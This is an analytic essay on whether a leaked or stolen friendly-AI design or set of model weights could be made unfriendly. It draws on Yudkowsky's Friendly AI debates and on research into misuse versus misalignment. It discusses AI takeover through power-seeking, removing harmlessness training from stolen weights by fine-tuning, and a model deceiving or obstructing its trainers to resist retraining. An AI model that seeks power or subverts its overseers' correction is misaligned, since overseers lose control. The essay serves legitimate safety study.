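# Could a leaked or copied friendly AI design be used to build an unfriendly one?

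## What a friendly AI design is and what can be copied from it

Friendly AI is Eliezer Yudkowsky's term for a powerful artificial intelligence whose goals benefit humanity and continue to do so as the system changes itself. He set out the idea at book length in 2001 for the Singularity Institute, a small non-profit. Anyone building such a system has to work out how to make a machine intelligent and how to give it good goals. Others can use a solution to the first problem while ignoring the second.

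The resulting worry rests on four claims. People who work on a safe AI also learn how to build a capable one. What they learn can leak. Whoever receives it can remove or replace the goals that the designers intended. Once several developers have the same design, the one with the most hardware leads, whatever its system's goals. If all four claims hold, a project meant to prevent a dangerous AI could end up giving one to the owner of the largest data centre.

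"Design" here means everything someone would need to reproduce a system: the theory, the code, the training methods, the data and, for a modern system, the trained model itself. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that if every developer has the same algorithms, or even the same source code, the main things that can still separate them are computing power and data. He was writing about developers who publish by choice, but the reasoning applies equally to a leak. The resulting hardware race puts any developer that gives up speed or capability for safety at a disadvantage. Bostrom's example is a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one.

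### Friendly, non-friendly and aligned

Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, defined friendliness as actions and outcomes that a human would view as benevolent rather than malevolent. The term did not imply any particular mechanism, such as a copy of the human instinct for friendship. He described the opposite as "An AI that starts killing people." More broadly, a non-friendly AI is a capable AI whose goals are harmful or indifferent to people, whether its builder intended that or made a mistake. In one example of indifference, voiced by a sceptic in Yudkowsky's paper, an AI ordered to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, turns the whole solar system into computing material and exterminates humanity along the way.

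A Friendly AI in Yudkowsky's sense does not take orders from its makers. It would refuse any request from a programmer that it would refuse from any other human. He contrasted it with a toaster oven, which will set fire to bread as blindly as it will toast it. A Friendly AI would also have full access to its own goals, so its designers would have to build a system that regards harmful changes to those goals as undesirable. He compared it to Gandhi, who could have chosen to be evil but had no reason to.

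Alignment, the more common term today, is a weaker property than friendliness. An aligned AI tries to do what its designers or users want. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines misalignment as a propensity to act in ways that conflict with human intentions, values or norms, and adds that the intentions may be those of developers, users, a particular community or society as a whole. So whether a system counts as aligned depends on whose intentions it is judged against, and those people may want to cause harm.

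In Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), an exchange between a critic and a supporter of the Singularity Institute, Karnofsky imagined an AI that works like Google Maps. The user types in a goal, such as "become powerful", and the system works out the best course of action and displays it as instructions, but does not carry them out. The system is aligned in the sense that it does exactly what its user asks. Karnofsky thought it would still be dangerous if the user were greedy or malicious, and that research on friendliness would not help because such a user would not apply it. Tallinn agreed that the system was unsafe, though he worried about bugs as well as malice.

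Bostrom distinguishes the control problem, which is how to design AI systems that do what their designers intend, from the political problem, which is how to get the people who hold such systems to use them for the common good. Completely solving the control problem would not solve the political problem. Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), a blog essay, calls the harmful owner "Dr. Evil" and treats him as the lesser concern, because any usable control over a superintelligence would be more than humanity has a right to expect. The essay focuses instead on a race between a careful "Dr. Good" and a careless "Dr. Amoral". A leaked design could reach Dr. Evil, who would want the parts that make a system obey him, or Dr. Amoral, who would be content with the parts that make it work.

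### From a written goal system to a trained network

In 2001, Yudkowsky pictured friendliness as an architecture that programmers would deliberately write, covering both what the AI should value and how it should learn and correct those values. He expected the rest of the AI to take at least ten times as many programmer-hours. He presented this as good news, because it meant that a careful project need not be much slower than a careless one. But if he was right, at least nine tenths of the work on a Friendly AI would go into parts that someone could copy and use without the friendliness architecture.

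In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) suspected that AI was primarily a software problem that required new insight, and that faster hardware alone would not solve it. On that view, the thing to guard was an idea, which can be short enough to write down in a notebook.

Developers now build their leading systems by training them on data rather than writing out the rules by which they work. Each system is a neural network, made of layers of simple processing units joined by connections, and each connection has a number for its strength. These numbers are the model weights. When the network makes a mistake in training, an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve its performance, and over billions or trillions of examples the weights come to hold whatever the model has learned. The weights are stored in a file, and anyone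 with the file and suitable computers can run the model or train it further.

Training happens in stages that need very different amounts of compute. Pre-training, as Bengio and colleagues describe it, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a "base model" with broad knowledge. Fine-tuning trains a working model further, for example by showing it a smaller set of good answers or by rewarding some outputs and penalising others. It can change a model's values as well as add or change abilities, and developers do much of the work of making a model helpful and cautious at this stage. Fine-tuning needs far less compute than pre-training, and a stranger who has the weights can apply the same technique with different examples.

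Distillation copies a model's abilities without copying its weights, by training a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher" model. Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, points out that the method is not sinister in itself. Large developers routinely distil their own best models into smaller ones that are cheaper to run, and academics use distillation in research. But an outsider can also distil somebody else's model by asking it a great many questions and training on the answers.

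Dropping an AI's goals is a different task when they were trained into it rather than written by hand. Someone who copied a hand-written AI could hope to find the goal system in the source code and delete it, and someone who had only the theory could leave that part out. A trained network stores any restraint it has in the same weights as its skills, so someone who copied it and wanted to remove the restraint would have to train it again, at least a little.

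### What can escape, and what the receiver still lacks

Toner sorts an AI developer's trade secrets into the models themselves and the algorithms, data and hardware used to make them. Algorithms include theory, which is the general understanding of how a system could work, and code, which is the software that builds, trains and runs it. They also include algorithmic secrets, which are unpublished methods that let a developer get more capability from the same hardware, such as a model's internal layout, the sequence of steps in its training, or a small practical trick.

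| What escapes | What the receiver can do with it | What the receiver still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | Start in a promising direction and avoid some dead ends | Working code, data, practical know-how, compute |
| Code | Repeat or adapt the training procedure without writing it afresh | Data, the know-how that nobody wrote down, compute for a training run |
| Algorithmic secrets | Get more capability from hardware already in hand | Data, staff able to apply the methods, compute |
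| Training data | Train a better model, or recreate some of a rival's skills | The training recipe, compute |
| Model weights | Run the finished model at once, fine-tune it, build on it | Compute to run it on a large scale; the data, recipe and much greater compute for a successor |
| Outputs | Train another model to imitate the abilities on display | The weights, a base model to start from, the rest of the training process and its compute |

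Nearly everything worth stealing from an AI of the kind Yudkowsky imagined would have been in its code. The weights are now the main target, because a trained network's code produces very little without data and chips. Toner estimates that the weights file for a leading model is several terabytes, which makes it awkward but possible to steal. A thief who succeeds gets the model's capabilities without needing the expert team, the months of research or the tens to hundreds of millions of dollars that went into training. Developers therefore generally make the weights their top security priority.

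Toner notes that an algorithmic secret, by contrast, may amount to a few sentences, perhaps just one in an internal message, and that researchers who change jobs often carry such secrets in their heads between companies and countries. This part of the older worry still largely applies despite the change in technology. Stolen weights fall behind as the original developer moves on, unless the thief can improve them. A good training method has no immediate use, but it can help with every model the receiver trains afterwards.

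Compute appears in every row of the table's last column because it is the one ingredient that nobody can copy. Bostrom uses the economists' term "non-rival goods" for software and knowledge of algorithms, because one person's use of them leaves just as much for everybody else. But two developers cannot use the same chip at the same time. Chip designs can leak, but Toner thinks they are of limited use to a thief without access to a leading-edge factory. A single Taiwanese company, TSMC, operates the overwhelming majority of those factories.

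How much a lack of compute limits the recipient depends on what leaked. Someone who receives theory, code or data must still pay for all of the pre-training, while someone who receives weights needs only enough machines to run the model and perhaps fine-tune it. A party with modest hardware would therefore most want the weights. A party with a great deal of hardware could use all six.

### Leak, theft, release and copying through outputs

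A design can get out in several ways, which differ mostly in who ends up with it. In a leak, someone with authorized access lets material out, through carelessness or by breaking a confidence, and it may reach one rival or the whole internet. In a theft, someone takes it on purpose, by breaking into a network or misusing insider access. Thieves have every reason to keep what they took secret, so a theft tends to create one new holder, while a public leak can create any number. Real cases won't always fit one category. For example, a researcher who joins a competitor brings along knowledge of how the old employer trained its models, perhaps without having stolen anything.

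A developer can deliberately release an open-weight model, which is one whose weights anyone can download. "Open source" is a stronger label that also covers components such as the code, training data and documentation, on terms that let people use, study, modify and share the model for any purpose. According to Bengio and colleagues, people still disagree about which components the label requires. A developer that keeps its weights closed can still sell access through an application programming interface (API), which lets customers send questions and receive answers while the weights stay on the developer's machines. Bostrom stresses that openness comes in many kinds and degrees. For instance, a developer could publish its safety techniques and goals but hold back its source code.

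Someone can copy from a model through its outputs without a break-in or an insider, by signing up as a customer, collecting answers in bulk and using them for distillation. The large American developers regard this as a breach of their terms of service when the aim is to build a competing product. Toner insists that distillation cannot copy a whole model. It lets a developer speed up or skip some phases of its work, most often creating training data, but the developer must still do the rest of the training on its own hardware.

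## The original argument in the Friendly AI debate

Worry about a leaked design developed over about a dozen years, in papers by Singularity Institute staff and in arguments with readers who doubted the institute's plan. In 2001 Yudkowsky was already uneasy about fast hardware, but he wanted the theory of Friendliness to spread as widely as possible. By early 2013 the institute was deciding case by case which results to publish.

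### Hardware and rivals in the early texts

In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky pictured progress in AI as a line descending toward a row of peaks. The line was the intelligence researchers needed to build an AI, which fell as computers got faster, and the peaks were the best existing projects. When the line touched the highest peak, the leading project would be able to build one. With vast computing power, any good hacker might be able to do it, and with a global network a million times as powerful as a human brain, people might create an AI by accident.

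He thought faster hardware would make AI easier to build but would not do the same for Friendliness, which he treated as a matter of architecture, content and depth of understanding. In 2001, he thought, it still took more genius to build an AI than to make one Friendly. Faster chips would narrow that gap and eventually reverse it, so that people who could never have worked out a theory of Friendliness would be able to build an AI. He therefore did not think waiting was safe.

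Yudkowsky's reassurance that a careful project need not be much slower than a careless one also depended on computing power being just sufficient for AI. With abundant computing power, builders could turn to directed evolution, in which a computer generates many variants of a program, keeps the ones that do best and repeats the process. Friendliness is harder to achieve that way and would take more of the programmers' effort than any other part of the work, so a project that "cheated" by skipping it would finish first. He thought humanity might survive if ten leading projects were in that situation, but not if a hundred were.

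A careful project would also need time for checking. He proposed a "controlled ascent", in which an AI that had begun to improve itself rapidly would slow down while its programmers caught up. The delay had to be short compared with the project's lead over its rivals, so a leak that reduced the lead would also leave less time to check whether the AI's goals were sound.

None of this led Yudkowsky to recommend secrecy about Friendliness. He wrote that if money came to matter more than brilliance, humanity's safety would depend on how widely AI researchers knew and accepted a workable theory of Friendliness. The institute hoped to hire a "Friendship Evangelist" to help other projects, including commercial ones. This person would stay off the institute's own development team so they could sign other projects' non-disclosure agreements. The institute also hoped that all projects would share what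 they learned about Friendliness, as long as this didn't compromise trade secrets. That exception only works if people can distinguish knowledge about Friendliness from knowledge about building an AI, and the later argument was largely about whether they can.

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposed that a Friendly AI should do roughly what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and had grown up further together. He also listed ways of wiping out the human species, which he considered a much easier problem. Builders could tinker until something worked, without understanding why, or use brute force, helped by Moore's Law, the steady growth in chips' computing power. The item closest to the worry about leaks is a builder whose theory of intelligence is good enough to let an AI improve itself repeatedly while keeping the same goal, but who doesn't know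 how to choose a goal that does what the builder thinks it does. Someone who received only the technical half of a Friendly AI would be in that position.

People sometimes asked Yudkowsky what would happen if al-Qaeda's programmers wrote an AI. He answered that it would cover the solar system with tiny copies of the Qur'an. He worried more about well-intentioned researchers with venture capital, because he expected them to fail in the same way and to do it first. Their AI would produce smiley faces or reward buttons instead of Qur'ans. He then considered terrorists brilliant enough to solve the technical problems of Friendly AI, who would have to be cautious and good at doubting themselves. He suggested that such people might also fear their own moral mistakes, and might then choose a goal that included the wishes of all humanity, much as he had.

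This reassurance assumes that whoever launches the AI has also done the research, because doing the research weeds out reckless people. A group with a stolen solution would need only enough skill to use it, and could still be reckless.

### A design that others "could grab"

The fullest account of the institute's belief in its own design is *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan*, an early 2013 post on the forum LessWrong by two skeptics, Joshua Fox and Sotala. They described a two-step plan in which the institute would develop a perfect theory and then use it to build a safe artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with abilities as broad as a person's, before anyone else built an unsafe one.

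People at the institute had told Fox that their design would have a decisive advantage. They reasoned that nobody can add safety to a finished AI, so research on Friendliness has to settle basic questions of architecture. The answers would help anyone build an AGI, and another builder "could grab" them and save a lot of effort. As Fox and Sotala understood this view, everyone else was working from hopelessly misguided principles and would succeed only when hardware allowed crude methods close to brute force. If so, the institute's notes could save a careless rival years of waiting for faster computers.

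Fox and Sotala doubted that the theory would be enough to build a working AI. Even if it described an ideal intelligence, a working system would also need many heuristics (rules of thumb that usually give good results) and other compromises. They compared the theory to AIXI, a mathematical definition of a perfect AI whose proponents had so far built only toy versions. They expected a team free of the safety constraint to win the race with a big, messy system like OpenCog, an AGI project that deliberately combined many imperfect techniques. They also pointed out that a proof of Friendliness could be wrong.

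So they wanted the institute to put some effort into safety measures for messy systems. As an illustration, they compared a 10% chance of achieving complete safety with a 40% chance of achieving measures that were only 40% safe. The first option gives a 10% chance of a good outcome, and the second gives 16%.

In a comment on Fox and Sotala's post, Yudkowsky complained of "strawmanning" and said that nobody at the institute was holding out for perfection. He objected to the 40% figure because an AI might rewrite itself a billion times. If each rewrite has a small independent chance *p* of corrupting the goals, the chance that they survive *n* rewrites is (1 − *p*)^*n*. He gave no value for *p*, but even at one in a hundred million, the goals would survive a billion rewrites only about once in 22,000 attempts. A designer content with 40% would never examine the problem closely enough to notice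 this. He wanted methods that removed the independent chance of failure at each step, and he did not know how to add them to a system built without them in mind.

Another commenter replied that Fox and Sotala had already granted this for a sudden takeoff, in which the first AGI quickly improves itself far beyond human ability. They disagreed about whether such a takeoff was inevitable. In a slower transition, imperfect measures might hold long enough for somebody to finish a better design.

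Fox then asked why the institute kept any of its research secret, since it presumably wanted others to use its safety mechanisms. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the institute, replied under Fox and Sotala's post that it had to decide case by case. He was due to meet Yudkowsky and a few others the following week to discuss whether to publish one result. (The institute later made secrecy its default for new research.) He wrote that the institute's design "probably won't" have a lead over others. The institute could still try to gain one, he wrote, and it could build relationships with the leading AGI researchers of the next few decades and share safety work with them, while watching for information that might do harm.

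How much a leak would matter depends on how long the other builders would have taken without it. If Fox and Sotala were right, an unconstrained team would win anyway, and the institute's theory would save it only a little time. If the institute's own people were right, a leak could save other builders all the time that brute force would have taken. The case for secrecy was therefore strongest for those who thought most highly of the institute's ideas. Muehlhauser's modest forecast weakens that case but doesn't remove it, because a rival who is ahead in everything else might still be missing one insight.

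### Can the goals be separated from the rest?

All of this assumes that a recipient could use a Friendly AI design without its friendliness. One commenter on Fox and Sotala's post explained how this could happen. Before anyone can build a provably Friendly AI, they may have to learn how to build an AI that works with an arbitrary utility function, a rule that scores how desirable each outcome should be to the system. Specifying the right function could then take much longer. A leak in the meantime would give rivals a method for making an AI pursue almost any goal before anyone had a safe goal to give it.

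Yudkowsky's 2008 essay *Ghosts in the Machine* seems at first to rule out using a friendly AI design to build an unfriendly one. He was answering people who assumed that an AI able to edit its own code would remove its programmers' constraints. They imagined a selfish AI with an added conscience module that overrode its natural impulses. He replied that a Friendly AI has no such underlying impulses: "You just build the conscience, and that is the AI."

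He illustrated the mistake with a student who had to write a program that would work out a cookie recipe for any number of people. The student typed in instructions to preheat the oven, combine the ingredients and mix until smooth, as if someone inside the computer could follow them. There is no one inside an AI either, so if programmers leave out the part that makes decisions, nothing else will make them.

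According to *Ghosts in the Machine*, someone who steals an AI of this kind can't delete its safety part, because there is no separate part to delete. The same process works out what would be good for people and chooses the AI's actions, and without it the machine does nothing. The first section's picture of a thief who finds the goal system in the source code and cuts it out is therefore too simple.

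But the thief can write in a different goal instead of leaving a gap. If all of an AI's wishes follow from its code, it has no attachment to its first programmer's goal before it is switched on. In *Ghosts in the Machine*, Yudkowsky uses Deep Blue as one example. The chess computer chose better moves than its programmers could have, although every move followed from their code. A chess program of that type searches through possible continuations and scores the positions they lead to. If someone reversed the scores, the same search would look just as thoroughly for ways to lose.

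It is less clear how hard it would be to give a Friendly AI a new goal. In 2004 Yudkowsky treated keeping a goal stable and choosing the goal as separate problems, which suggests that a method for keeping goals stable would work for many different goals. The same applies to the rewriting problem he put to Fox and Sotala. A method that keeps a goal intact through a billion rewrites would be among the most valuable results of Friendliness research, and it would be as useful for a harmful goal as for a good one.

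The 2001 design offers more protection. Yudkowsky wanted an AI that could judge its goals as a whole, including how it came to have them. If someone inserted content with no justification behind it, even deep in the system, the AI was supposed to notice and remove it. A mature AI of this kind would presumably treat a thief's new goal as an error. This protection works only if the thief copies the system once it can judge its goals in this way, and leaves that ability intact. Someone with the source code could make the change before the first run, and someone with only the theory could build a system that never questions its goals.

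Yudkowsky claimed that nobody could plug Friendliness into an existing AI. In his comment on Fox and Sotala's post, he compared it to making Google Maps play chess with its route-finding algorithm. His claim is about adding a very demanding goal to a system that nobody designed to hold one, so it doesn't show that goals and capability are inseparable. Putting a worse goal into a system designed to hold goals reliably is a different task, and probably an easier one, since almost any goal that leaves people out would be dangerous.

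A thief would find it harder to get an AI that served him. He would have to specify his goal so that the AI did what he meant, a step Yudkowsky expected most people to fail. An incomplete design would therefore be more likely to accidentally produce an AI indifferent to everybody than a working tool for a tyrant. A complete design would include a method for specifying goals correctly, which the "Dr. Evil" of the earlier debate would need.

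### Harm from a careful project

Wei Dai, a programmer known for his work in cryptography, asked the institute how talented a team would have to be before its attempt at a Friendly AI did more good than harm. Among the direct harms he listed, the team might accidentally create a non-friendly AI while experimenting to better understand AGI. It might complete what it believed was a Friendly AI but get the philosophy, theory or code wrong. It might also leak advances that let others build a non-friendly AI, or start an arms race. Dai wasn't convinced that even world-class researchers would do more good than harm. Greater skill should reduce errors, but it would also make the results more useful to anyone who obtained them.

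Carl Shulman, who worked with Yudkowsky on the 2010 paper about catastrophic risks, answered that scientific talent was probably the wrong thing to measure, because talented people are more likely to achieve both good and bad outcomes. He put more weight on the institution's culture and on the team's rationality and motives, which would be tested partly through background checks. If a credible team began to form, he planned to influence who joined it and what information they saw. He also favoured having the team first test whether a robust theory of Friendly AI was feasible, advance that theory before writing code, and begin with the problems most relevant to Friendliness and least relevant to building an AGI.

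Background checks and limits on information help more against leaks by insiders than against break-ins by outsiders. Shulman's order of work offers more protection, because a team that has not yet learned how to build an AGI has less to leak. But it depends on finding Friendliness problems whose solutions are of little use to other builders. The people Fox had spoken to believed that Friendliness research necessarily involved general design decisions. To the extent that they were right, Shulman's order could only postpone the dangerous results.

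Shulman also expected a well-chosen team to recognise its own limits and abandon any design it could not show to be safe, which would make failure much more likely to result in no AI at all and less likely to result in a non-friendly one. Dai answered that he feared a false proof would lead the team to go ahead when it should have stopped. After decades of research, cryptographers still publish security proofs that are wrong or that rest on a bad definition of security, and he expected proofs of Friendliness to be much more error-prone. Even a team that abandons an unsafe design in time can still suffer a leak, because whatever it learned about making the system capable remains on its computers and in its members' heads.

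### The case for openness

Bill Hibbard, a scientist at the University of Wisconsin who debated Yudkowsky in 2003, thought that secrecy was itself the danger and that AI designs should be open. Outsiders can look for mistakes in an open design and see whose interests it serves, whereas with a secret design they have to trust the small group that holds it.

In the discussion under *Ghosts in the Machine*, a commenter called bambi reached a similar view by a different argument. To bambi, the institute's supporters seemed to answer every proposal for a limited, safer AI by objecting that somebody else would build one without the limits. The same objection applies to Friendly AI, since somebody else can build one without the friendliness. The only solution bambi could see was for the Friendly AI to take enough control of the world that nobody else could build an unfriendly one. Bambi argued that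 if the institute had already solved Friendliness, keeping it secret was pointless, and cited the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which a doomsday machine fails as a deterrent because its owners have not told anyone about it. If the institute had not solved Friendliness, bambi asked whether it was moral to work on the more dangerous parts of AI first.

In 2001 Yudkowsky shared some of this unease about secrecy. He objected to banning AI partly because a ban would take every project out of public view, stop the theory of Friendliness from spreading through universities, and give the advantage to countries or groups that ignored the ban. But he had little faith in formal supervision by outsiders. He expected legislators and review boards to choose rules that sounded strict but did not work, and he did not believe anyone could write a law that would guarantee a Friendly AI and also let a court verify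 compliance. He relied mainly on the most advanced projects having the brightest researchers. He did accept informal pressure from people who were free to judge how well a project was doing, though such people need to know a fair amount about the project to judge it.

Publishing a full design would help both careful builders who lacked a theory of Friendliness and careless builders who could not make an AI work. Yudkowsky's early enthusiasm for sharing makes sense if most builders are competent at AI and willing to adopt a good safety theory once they see one. The institute's later caution makes more sense if the theory also gives careless builders the capability they lack. Openness works worst when builders do not care whether humanity survives. Another commenter on Fox and Sotala's post pointed out that such builders will not use the safety ideas even if they are shared.

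## Does making an AI controllable make a copy easier to misuse?

A thief who gives a copied AI a new goal still has to specify that goal correctly, and Yudkowsky expected most people to fail. Much of alignment research aims to make this step easier by finding methods that let developers decide what a system will try to do. A method that works for the developers will usually work for anyone else who has the system, so making an AI more controllable also makes a stolen copy easier to misuse.

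The philosophers Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung examine this worry in detail in *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025). They use "AGI" in a strong sense, for a system that does virtually every kind of intellectual work much better than people, and they assume it pursues goals.

### Two risks that pull against each other

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung begin with a misaligned AGI capable of dominating humanity. It may well try to do so, because power and resources help with almost any goal. This idea, known as instrumental convergence, goes back to Bostrom and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. People might interfere with the AGI's plans, so it has a reason to take control away from them.

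Alignment removes that reason but creates a different danger, which Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung trace to Friederich (2023). He pointed out that a completely aligned AGI, by definition, tries to do whatever its operators want. People with a monopoly or near-monopoly on one might have far more power than any technology gives anyone today. They could use it to take over covertly, or to manipulate a population into accepting them as leaders. If many people had access, any of them could try. Anyone who believes that a misaligned AGI could overpower humanity should find this plausible too, since an aligned AGI would have the same abilities.

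The dangers of AI takeover and human misuse are connected because large-scale misuse seems to require alignment. Someone using an AI to set up a dictatorship needs it to follow the plan reliably. So work that makes an AI less likely to take over also makes it a usable tool, much like the obedient planner Karnofsky imagined in 2011.

In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) thinks the fundamental danger is the raw power a superintelligence would confer, and that much alignment work speeds progress toward catastrophic capabilities. The argument about control would hold even if alignment research never made any system more capable.

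Friederich derived the danger from the meaning of "aligned". Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think the meaning alone isn't enough to establish it. An aligned system serves the goals of some group, whose members can use it against everyone outside the group, because outsiders' interests don't count. But alignment doesn't require the group to be any particular size. It could include every being whose interests matter morally, which would leave nobody outside it.

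Alignment also comes in degrees. A system might be aligned enough not to seize power but not aligned enough to carry out a tyrant's plans. Another could be obedient enough for one catastrophic act of misuse and still be likely to seize power.

A system is *statically* aligned with *A* if its goals match *A*'s current goals, and *dynamically* aligned if they keep matching as *A*'s goals change. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung expect dynamic alignment to allow more misuse, and more sophisticated misuse. The distinction is especially important for a stolen copy. If the copy is statically aligned, the thief must change the goals its first owner gave it. If it is dynamically aligned, the thief might only need to persuade it that they now belong to *A*, and wouldn't need to do even that if *A* simply means "whoever is operating the system".

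So they conclude that the two risks trade off in practice, though they don't logically have to. They add that this wouldn't be enough reason to give up on alignment, because a technique that increases misuse risk may still be worth using if it reduces takeover risk by more.

### Objections to both halves

Sharadin (2024) objects to the takeover half, doubting that extreme power is generally more useful for a goal than moderate power. Seizing control of the world has drawbacks, and a capable AGI may find some specialised method that serves its goal better. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that these drawbacks would be small for a sufficiently superior system. They also expect developers to build systems with open-ended goals. A goal like "maximize pleasure" calls for unlimited resources, unlike "have fun tonight." And an AGI with time for both could use the specialised method and seek power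 as well, just as people who need water most still look after the rest of their health.

Another objection is that an AGI might not maximise anything. Training could instead leave it with competing habits, each triggered by particular situations. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that such a network can still learn to plan, and they expect any AGI to do so because planning is so useful. Even habits could lead an AGI towards power, since training selects habits that are useful. If all these predictions failed, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung would still compare a misaligned AGI to superintelligent aliens heading for Earth with unknown intentions.

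These replies make takeover credible, but they don't show that it is likely and aren't meant to. They include the concession that a system with limited goals, or one run by habits, might be misaligned and still pose a comparatively low takeover risk. Such a system might also be of little use to a thief, but it would probably be less useful to its rightful owner too. If takeover is much less likely than these replies suggest, the case against controllable systems gets stronger, because controllability would then add little safety in return for the misuse risk.

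The best reply to the misuse half is that *A* could include everyone. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung accept this as a conceptual point, but argue that in practice many different people may be able to overwrite a system's goals, so even people included in the original *A* are at risk. If the system leaks, the designers can still choose *A* for the system they run, but anyone who has a copy and knows how to retrain it can choose a different *A* for that copy.

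### What each technique gives its holder

The strength of the trade-off depends on how developers train the model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and developers fine-tune the first model to produce answers that the second scores highly. A newer variant omits the second model. Developers usually aim for a model that is helpful, honest and harmless. Helpfulness and honesty serve any user, so only harmlessness, which means withholding dangerous answers even from users who want them, hinders a malicious one.

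Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that a model with too little training in helpfulness or honesty would be much less dangerous to start with, even if nobody had trained it to be harmless. They also note that a tiny amount of further fine-tuning can overwrite the tendencies that this training produces. A thief would have an obvious reason to remove the harmlessness and keep the helpfulness and honesty.

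Constitutional AI works in a similar way, except that the feedback comes from a language model guided by written principles. An owner needs fewer people to rate answers, and can choose the principles. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung report that Bai and colleagues, who introduced Constitutional AI in 2022, acknowledged that the method made it "easier to train pernicious systems". Some saving for misusers is hard to avoid, since the method exists to make training a model's behaviour cheaper.

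Representation engineering changes a model's behaviour by altering the network's internal activity. Researchers first train a separate program to recognise what that activity represents, such as honesty. They can then insert that representation while the model runs to make it more honest or less inclined to seek power. They can use the same method to make it less honest or more inclined to seek power.

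| Technique | What it lets an owner do | Minimum access | Effect on misuse risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from human feedback | Shape behaviour to match chosen preferences | An API that allows fine-tuning | Raises it through helpfulness and honesty; harmlessness training partly offsets this |
| Constitutional AI | Do the same with far less human labour | The same, since it is a form of fine-tuning | Raises it further by making such training easier |
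| Representation engineering | Turn particular traits up or down inside the model | The model's internal activity, so in practice its designers or anyone with the weights | Raises it for anyone with that access, because control is precise and works in both directions |

An ordinary user without this access can still try a jailbreak, which is a prompt worded to get around a model's restrictions. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung see no solution to jailbreaks in sight, but they note that the failure of alignment techniques to prevent misuse doesn't show that the techniques make it more likely. They argue separately that alignment does make misuse more likely, because it makes a system's behaviour predictable and useful, and catastrophic misuse would be extremely hard without any alignment.

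Their main exception is robustness research, which aims to keep a system's behaviour stable in unfamiliar situations and under deliberate attack, without choosing what that behaviour should be. They see no comparably direct path from this work to a misuse catastrophe. But a perfectly robust system might be impossible to redirect, which would be a disaster if its builders had chosen its goals badly.

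This assessment is based on how the techniques work. It describes the matter as "necessarily speculative" and doesn't estimate how much any technique adds to the risk. The added risk depends partly on what a thief could already do. Learning from human feedback is a published method that developers use to make commercial products, so another safety paper about it may help a thief very little. A new technique that gave much finer control over a much more capable system could make a larger difference.

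### A thief in the designer's position

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung mostly discuss an AGI's users and its designers. They set thieves aside, because someone who steals the weights is effectively in the designers' position and largely the same reasoning applies. People who download leaked or published weights are in a similar position. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also mention that the original AGI could stay aligned while someone uses the same alignment techniques, perhaps together with stolen weights, to give a different AGI malicious goals.

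Unlike the designers, a thief may not be skilled at adapting AI systems. But the designers' own morals and outside supervision may restrain them. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung consider even this protection unstable, since a government or company could coerce designers into misusing their system. A thief has escaped the supervision altogether and has shown a willingness to break rules. Better alignment techniques also lower the skill needed to redirect a model, which reduces the thief's main disadvantage.

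### Designs that resist their owner

An obvious defence is to build an AGI that refuses to be misused. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung expect that this would work in most cases if the AGI held that goal firmly and was more capable than any human. Stable goals are usually considered a danger because a system that protects its goals will resist people who try to fix them, but here the system would also resist a thief who tried to change them.

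But developers have good reason to want the opposite, because they can't be sure that training has produced the goals they intended. They want a system they can stop and correct, a property researchers call corrigibility. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that if people can correct a system from outside, they can also repurpose it, even for catastrophic ends. Changing an AI's goals may require the same access as shutting it down, so a thief with that access could use the safety feature to control the AI.

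Making systems less independent doesn't solve this. An AGI that pursues few goals of its own is less likely to take over, but it cannot intentionally resist a bad order. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung worry most about a system in between, one aligned well enough to follow instructions and complete long tasks, but whose resistance to misuse can be bypassed. Commercial pressure favours such a system, since few customers want an assistant that resists them.

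Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, aims to make Claude open to human correction but resistant to misuse. It says Claude should prioritize not undermining human oversight, even over its broader ethics, because training is still far from perfect and people need to be able to find and correct harmful values. But this doesn't mean obeying whoever "has gained control over Claude's weights or training process". Claude should also refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately. People who seized power in the past needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and Anthropic wants Claude to be among the "many hands" that can refuse.

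Such refusals could frustrate a thief who simply runs the model and gives it orders, provided that the model recognises what he is doing. They offer much less protection against a thief who retrains it first, because fine-tuning doesn't need the model's agreement and can train away its disposition to refuse. The model could protect itself only by deceiving or obstructing the people training it, and few developers would want to teach it that, since it might do the same to them. A thief might also take a model that lacks this disposition, such as the base model from before refusal training or one of the specialised models that Anthropic says don't fully fit the constitution.

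A commenter on *Claude's new constitution*, a 2026 LessWrong post, knew several people who preferred making models obey orders, which the commenter described as OpenAI's strategy. They feared that a model with long-term goals could decide to subvert human control for the greater good, whereas a model that only follows the day's instructions would have no such goal. Obedience offers some defence against takeover, but it is about the worst available defence against theft, because a stolen model would obey its new owner immediately.

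No design yet solves this problem. If an AI's values could not be changed by any owner, a thief could not change them either, but the designers' mistakes would be permanent, so this approach would suit only designers who were already sure they had chosen well. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung propose looking for ways to prevent takeover that don't give anyone fine-grained control of the system's behaviour, which they call "worst-case AI safety". They also want developers to test what their own staff, or someone with stolen weights, could make a system do.

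### Near misses

One danger is that a copy could serve the wrong person. Another possible danger is the detailed account of human values inside an AI, since a small change to it could be worse than leaving it out.

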